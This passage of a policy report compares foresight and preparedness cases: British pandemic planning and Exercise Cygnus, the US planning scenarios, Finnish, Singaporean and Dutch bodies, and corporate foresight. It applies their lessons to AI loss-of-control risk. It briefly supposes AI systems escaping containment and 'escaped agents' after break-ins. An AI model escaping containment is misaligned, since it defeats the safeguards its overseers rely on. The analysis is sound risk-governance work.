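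For AI catastrophe, it may be better to ask for a range of probabilities than a single number. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues for this using the example of a six-sided die. One face has a star and three others might have one. The chance of rolling a star is therefore at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6, and more rolls of an imaginary die won't narrow that range. CSET recommends mathematical methods that keep the lower figure ("belief") separate from the upper one ("plausibility").

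Officials compiling a risk register might decide that the evidence supports at least a 0.01% chance of a loss-of-control disaster and can't exclude 3%. On the British scale, the likelihood score would then range from 1 to 3. Recording both ends would make the entry harder to rank, but a minister could see how much the score depended on what officials didn't know, and could ask which research or testing would narrow the range.

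## Case studies of foresight and preparedness for other disasters

Some governments had already ranked the danger, written scenarios or held an exercise before a pandemic, hurricane or flood occurred. Their plans can be compared with the real event, which is not yet possible for an AI catastrophe.

### Pandemic influenza in Britain

British officials ranked pandemic influenza as the country's most serious civil emergency risk from 2005 until just before Covid-19. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the public inquiry into the pandemic, quotes the briefing Matt Hancock received when he became health secretary in July 2018. Officials told him that the chance of a pandemic was 3% a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century, and that the reasonable worst case was 750,000 deaths. A 3% annual chance comes to about 14% over five years. Influenza therefore had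 an entry on the risk register, a probability, an estimated death toll and the top ranking, all of which loss of control over AI lacks.

Hallett still concludes that Britain was badly prepared, partly because officials had foreseen the wrong disease. Their risk assessments contained two scenarios for infectious disease. In the 2019 assessment, the influenza scenario involved 820,000 deaths and the scenario for any other new disease involved 200. The health department had based the second scenario on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, although its expert committee had said such an outbreak was likely but had not estimated its impact. Nobody scored the risk of another virus spreading as widely as influenza.

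Hallett disagrees with the several witnesses who called Covid-19 a "black swan", meaning an event nobody could reasonably have foreseen. She points out that SARS and MERS, both caused by coronaviruses, had already shown what might happen. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit, had a better defence. She argued that nobody can plan for everything, that her unit lacked the staff to work through many pandemic scenarios, and that Britain relied on adapting its capabilities quickly. But planning for one more scenario is far short of planning for everything, and Public Health England had designed the capability that most needed adapting, its testing and contact tracing, for only a few hundred cases.

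The assumptions behind the influenza scenario probably weakened preparedness as much as the choice of virus did. Officials estimated deaths on the assumption that the government would take no countermeasures. That is a reasonable way to measure a danger, but planners then treated the deaths as unavoidable and prepared mainly to cope with them. Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the prime minister in October 2013 that officials used the assessment fairly well for handling emergencies but unevenly for preventing them. He raised the issue with the Cabinet Office twice more in 2014. An AI scenario that begins after a system has escaped could likewise lead planners to prepare for the damage and neglect the safeguards that would have kept the system contained.

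Editions of the assessments from 2008 to 2019 also stated, apparently wrongly, that the health department had a national plan for SARS. The inquiry asked for the plan, received only interim plans from two health agencies, and was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

Nobody had listed a coronavirus pandemic as a risk, though it would surely have cleared the probability floors that officials used. In 2014 and 2016 they excluded any risk with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance over five years, and in 2019 any with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance over one or two years. (The 2019 figure is presumably the source of the floor that some writers attribute to the current register.)

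### From Exercise Cygnus to Covid-19

Britain's failure to act on pandemic risk is easier to date than any failure to foresee it. In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation set in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic with 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The organisers identified 22 detailed lessons and concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic.

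Ministers met to discuss pandemic influenza in February 2017, but Hallett found that nobody at the meeting mentioned this conclusion. They agreed to consider asking non-essential workers to stay at home, planning for several kinds of pandemic, and using more radical ways of limiting transmission. The board that officials set up to do the work left all three out of its plan that April.

The ministers' committee never met again. The board did not meet for a year from November 2018, while the government prepared to leave the European Union without a deal. In June 2020, when Covid-19 was already spreading, 14 of the 22 lessons were unfinished.

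Brexit explains only part of the delay. The board's original deadline was early 2018, and the no-deal work expanded sharply only later that year. Hammond had already warned in August 2017 that the programme lacked resources. Two former ministers, Oliver Dowden and Michael Gove, told the inquiry that the Brexit work had helped, and Dowden said it had left the government with about 15,000 extra staff. It also increased stocks of critical medicines. Their claim is plausible, but the benefit was accidental, since Brexit planning was not intended to prepare for a virus.

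Hancock said hearing about Cygnus and the board had reassured him. The exercise may therefore have made a minister less worried without making the country much safer.

It is less clear how much the unfinished lessons mattered. Hallett thinks Britain would have been far better prepared if it had acted on all its past exercises. But the lessons of Cygnus alone were largely about overloaded hospitals, social care and managing deaths. According to the UK government's *Exercise Cygnus Report*, the exercise concentrated on the treatment and escalation phases, which come after detection and assessment. Acting on these lessons might have protected people in care homes, but it would not have created mass testing. The weakness in social care was a failure to act on a known problem, while the lack of mass testing owed much more to the missing scenario.

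After Exercise Cygnus, officials completed a draft bill of emergency powers, which the government adapted into the Coronavirus Act of March 2020. This is the decision most clearly traceable to the exercise, because much of the text was written before the virus emerged.

South Korea and Taiwan had prepared for the scenario that Britain missed, because they had lived through milder versions of it. After its MERS outbreak in 2015, South Korea created isolation rooms and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. Taiwan drew on its experience of SARS. Both quickly identified and isolated early Covid-19 cases. British officials had begun to study East Asian quarantine methods but had suspended the work to save staff time.

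### What Britain has changed

Hallett made ten recommendations. The UK government (2025) reported in July that a committee of the National Security Council now oversees resilience, and that the Cabinet Office and the responsible department jointly lead the response to every whole-system emergency. Officials have also written an internal plan for each catastrophic risk, including the thresholds at which the Cabinet Office would take over.

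Ministers rejected both a single strategy for the whole United Kingdom and an independent statutory body to examine preparedness. Instead of that body, panels of outside experts were due to start work in April 2026, each examining one major risk at a time. The government promises to publish their recommendations and report what it has done about them, except where secrecy prevents it. That is an improvement on Cygnus, although a minister can abolish a panel more easily than a body created by Parliament.

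In March 2026 the UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* replaced the 2011 influenza strategy. According to the ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2026), it is backed by around £1 billion for health protection in the current spending period. Health protection covers more than pandemics, so the strategy may receive only part of that money. The strategy sets out what to build by 2030, and the government stresses that it is not a plan for responding to a pandemic.

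Early findings from Exercise Pegasus, a much larger simulation held in autumn 2025, informed the strategy. According to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, the organisers used a new enterovirus from a fictional island. This scenario went beyond influenza but still tested only one disease. The government scheduled the full report for winter 2026, about a year after the live phases, whereas Hallett wanted such reports within three months of an exercise.

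The new committee, the expert panels and the strategy all came after Covid-19 and the inquiry. Influenza had been at or near the top of the register for 15 years, but its ranking had not led to similar measures.

### The American planning scenarios

Recent experience drew South Korea's attention to the right danger, but it can also narrow the range of dangers a government considers. After the September 2001 attacks, a December 2003 presidential directive led American officials to draft scenarios for emergency planners, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Officials outline scenarios for terror training*. The federal document, *National Planning Scenarios* (2006), contains 15. Three are natural disasters (pandemic influenza, an earthquake and a hurricane) and the other 12 are attacks, which confirms the count that Mengesha and colleagues give.

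The mix of scenarios mattered because officials used them to decide which capabilities the country needed, and at what level, and to design national exercises. Officials did not assign probabilities to the scenarios, and they acknowledged that no intelligence or police agency knew of credible, specific evidence that anyone was planning such attacks.

The drafters had a reasonable explanation for the imbalance. They wanted the smallest set of scenarios that covered the full range of responses. A nerve agent, a dirty bomb and contaminated food call for different equipment, while many natural disasters call for similar shelters and rescue teams. The fact that 12 of the 15 scenarios were attacks therefore does not mean that the drafters thought attacks made up 80% of the danger. Even so, they included four chemical attacks and left out what they called "frequently occurring natural disasters".

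The scenarios probably preserved the emphasis on terrorism more than they caused it. According to the White House review of Hurricane Katrina, the government had already reorganised itself after September 2001 to defeat terrorism. A list of needed capabilities derived from the scenarios would then have included much of what the country was already buying.

A list of scenarios also hides differences in scale. Brookings (2016) gives projections of 87,000 deaths for pandemic influenza and 13,000 deaths and injuries for an anthrax attack, but each counts as one scenario out of 15. Relative to population, the British influenza scenario was about 40 times as deadly as the American one, although both governments were preparing for much the same hazard. Covid-19 later killed more than a million Americans.

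In July 2004, officials simulated a hurricane that flooded New Orleans, in an exercise called Hurricane Pam, and projected more than 60,000 deaths. As with Cygnus, they identified the work needed to prepare, but they had not finished the resulting plans when Katrina struck 13 months later.

Congress responded in October 2006. The law, reproduced in Justia's *2015 US Code* (2015), allows emergency planners to write scenarios that reflect the relative risk of all hazards, including natural disasters. A later federal *Strategic National Risk Assessment* covers floods, earthquakes and pandemics. It seems to have taken a second disaster to correct the emphasis left by the first. Officials who write AI scenarios soon after the break-ins of 2026 could make the same mistake by writing many scenarios about escaped agents and few about other risks.

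### Permanent foresight offices

Before Covid-19, the Cambridge researchers Recchia and Belfield praised two permanent government bodies for long-term thinking, Finland's parliamentary Committee for the Future and Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures. In the same article they called Britain a world leader in national risk assessment. Britain's method was highly regarded at the time, so a good reputation is poor evidence that a method works.

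The Finnish parliament set up its Committee for the Future in 1993 and later made it permanent. Once in each parliamentary term, the government submits a report on the long-term future, and the committee drafts parliament's reply. Ministers therefore have to address the long term, which most foresight offices cannot require. But the committee rarely handles bills and controls no budget. Vesa Koskimaa and Tapio Raunio, political scientists who studied it in 2020, saw more value in it as a forum for long-term debate than as a direct influence on policy. It is much harder to trace a particular law or budget to the committee than to trace the exchange of reports.

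Singapore's defence ministry began using scenarios in the 1980s. The government added a horizon-scanning programme after the SARS outbreak and the Centre for Strategic Futures in 2009. The centre is part of the Prime Minister's Office, which gives it powerful support. Officials who helped to build the system wrote much of the published account of its influence, and they tend to describe better discussions rather than specific decisions. The evidence that foresight changed decisions is therefore weak. Singapore might also plan well ahead without a foresight centre, because its government is wealthy and the same party has ruled since independence.

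In the United States, the Strategic Futures Group produced the *Global Trends* reports for the National Intelligence Council. In the 2008 edition, the council warned that a new, highly contagious respiratory disease could cause a pandemic by 2025, and listed the SARS coronavirus as one possibility. This forecast was better than Britain's two scenarios, but the United States still entered 2020 short of tests and masks.

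In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced that she was closing the group. Her office claimed that its draft of the next report violated professional standards and served a political agenda. Whether or not the claim was fair, the group had little protection once the official in charge wanted it closed.

### Dutch flood planning

Dutch flood planners have a much better record of turning foresight into spending, though here too a disaster came first. Engineers had warned that the dikes were too low years before the 1953 flood, which killed 1,836 people in the Netherlands. After the flood, the government built the Delta Works, a system of dams and storm barriers.

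The Dutch stand out because they kept preparing for floods without another disaster on that scale. In 2008 a government committee recommended preparing for a higher sea level. A law in force since 2012 established a Delta Commissioner, who proposes a programme to the cabinet every year, and a Delta Fund of roughly €1 billion a year.

Planners use several scenarios because they do not know how fast the sea will rise. They work out the conditions in which each measure would no longer be enough, identify what could replace it, and monitor the sea and rivers to decide when to switch. This lets them start without agreeing on a forecast for 2100. On sandy coasts, for example, they can add more sand each year if the sea rises faster.

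Dutch law has incorporated these results since 2017. Its flood standards aim to ensure that, by 2050, no one behind a dike has more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood. The standards are stricter where a flood could kill many people at once or do great economic damage.

That second test matters for rare catastrophes. In the earlier example, event B gave each resident a 1 in 60,000 chance of dying over five years, or about 1 in 300,000 a year. That risk would easily pass the Dutch test for individuals, even though the event would kill a million people. A government that used only the individual test would see little reason to act.

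In the Dutch case, foresight can be clearly traced to decisions because the scenarios, the programme and the money are parts of one process. In 2014 the OECD praised Dutch water management but found that the public had little awareness of flood risk. Funding has apparently continued without constant public fear. AI planners have a harder task because they have no agreed equivalent of a water level to show when a safeguard is about to fail.

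### Foresight and company profits

Companies' financial performance is easier to measure than preparedness. René Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum assessed the foresight practices of several dozen firms in 2008 and compared them with what each firm's business environment required. In a 2018 paper, they reported that by 2015 the well-prepared firms were 33% more profitable than the average and their growth in market value was 200% higher.

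The study measured foresight before profits, so the profits of 2015 cannot have caused it. But firms that were already successful in 2008 could afford more foresight, and good managers may produce both foresight and profits. Suppose half of all firms are well managed and earn a 20% return, while the rest earn 6%, so the average firm earns 13%. Suppose also that 80% of the well-managed firms and 20% of the others practise foresight. Firms with foresight will then earn 17.2% on average, even if foresight has no effect. That is 32% more than the average firm, almost the same lead as in the study.

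Firms that went bankrupt or were taken over before 2015 would also be missing from the final comparison. Even if foresight does raise profits, the result may not apply to ministries, because a firm that misses a change in its market can lose customers within a few years, while a ministry that ignores the risk of a rare catastrophe will usually face no consequences.

### Owners, budgets and duties to respond

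Dutch flood planning has a named owner, a budget tied to the plan, and a duty to respond to it. Each of the other public cases lacked at least one of these.

| Case | Decision traceable to foresight | Strength of the tracing | What was weak or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| British pandemic planning before 2020 | Draft emergency bill | Strong, but for one bill | Protected resources; a public duty to respond |
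| US planning scenarios | Capability targets and exercises | Strong for exercises, weak for budgets | A duty to reflect all hazards |
| Finland's committee | Regular government report on the future | Strong for the report, weak for policy | A budget link |
| Singapore's centre | No clear public example | Weak | A public duty to respond |
| US Strategic Futures Group | No clear public example | Weak | A secure owner; a duty to respond |
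| Dutch flood planning | Legal standards and yearly spending | Strong | None of the three |

In Britain, giving the health department formal responsibility for pandemic planning was not enough. The department chaired the board jointly with the Cabinet Office, but the ministers to whom the board reported had stopped meeting. The board's staff could also be diverted to each new crisis. One official counted at least 32 emergencies since 2009 that had made the Cabinet Office move resources between competing demands.

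No one had to answer in public for the lessons that had not been fully implemented, either. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the Cygnus report only after another organisation took legal action in 2020. Councils are responsible for much of social care, which was one of the main weaknesses the exercise found.

Six well-known cases cannot prove that these conditions cause governments to act. The Dutch may have all three because voters and politicians already cared about floods. If so, copying the arrangements for a less popular cause would achieve less. The British case does give some direct evidence that funding matters, because officials recorded at the time that a lack of resources was delaying the work.

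Britain has parts of each arrangement for AI. The science ministry owns a register that includes loss of control, but nobody has to respond to it publicly. Burnham's Cabinet committee provides a senior owner, as the ministers' committee of 2017 did until it stopped meeting. The AI Security Institute has new money, but its funding is not tied to a published scenario or plan. The prime minister answered the institute's letter in November 2026 but did not have to.
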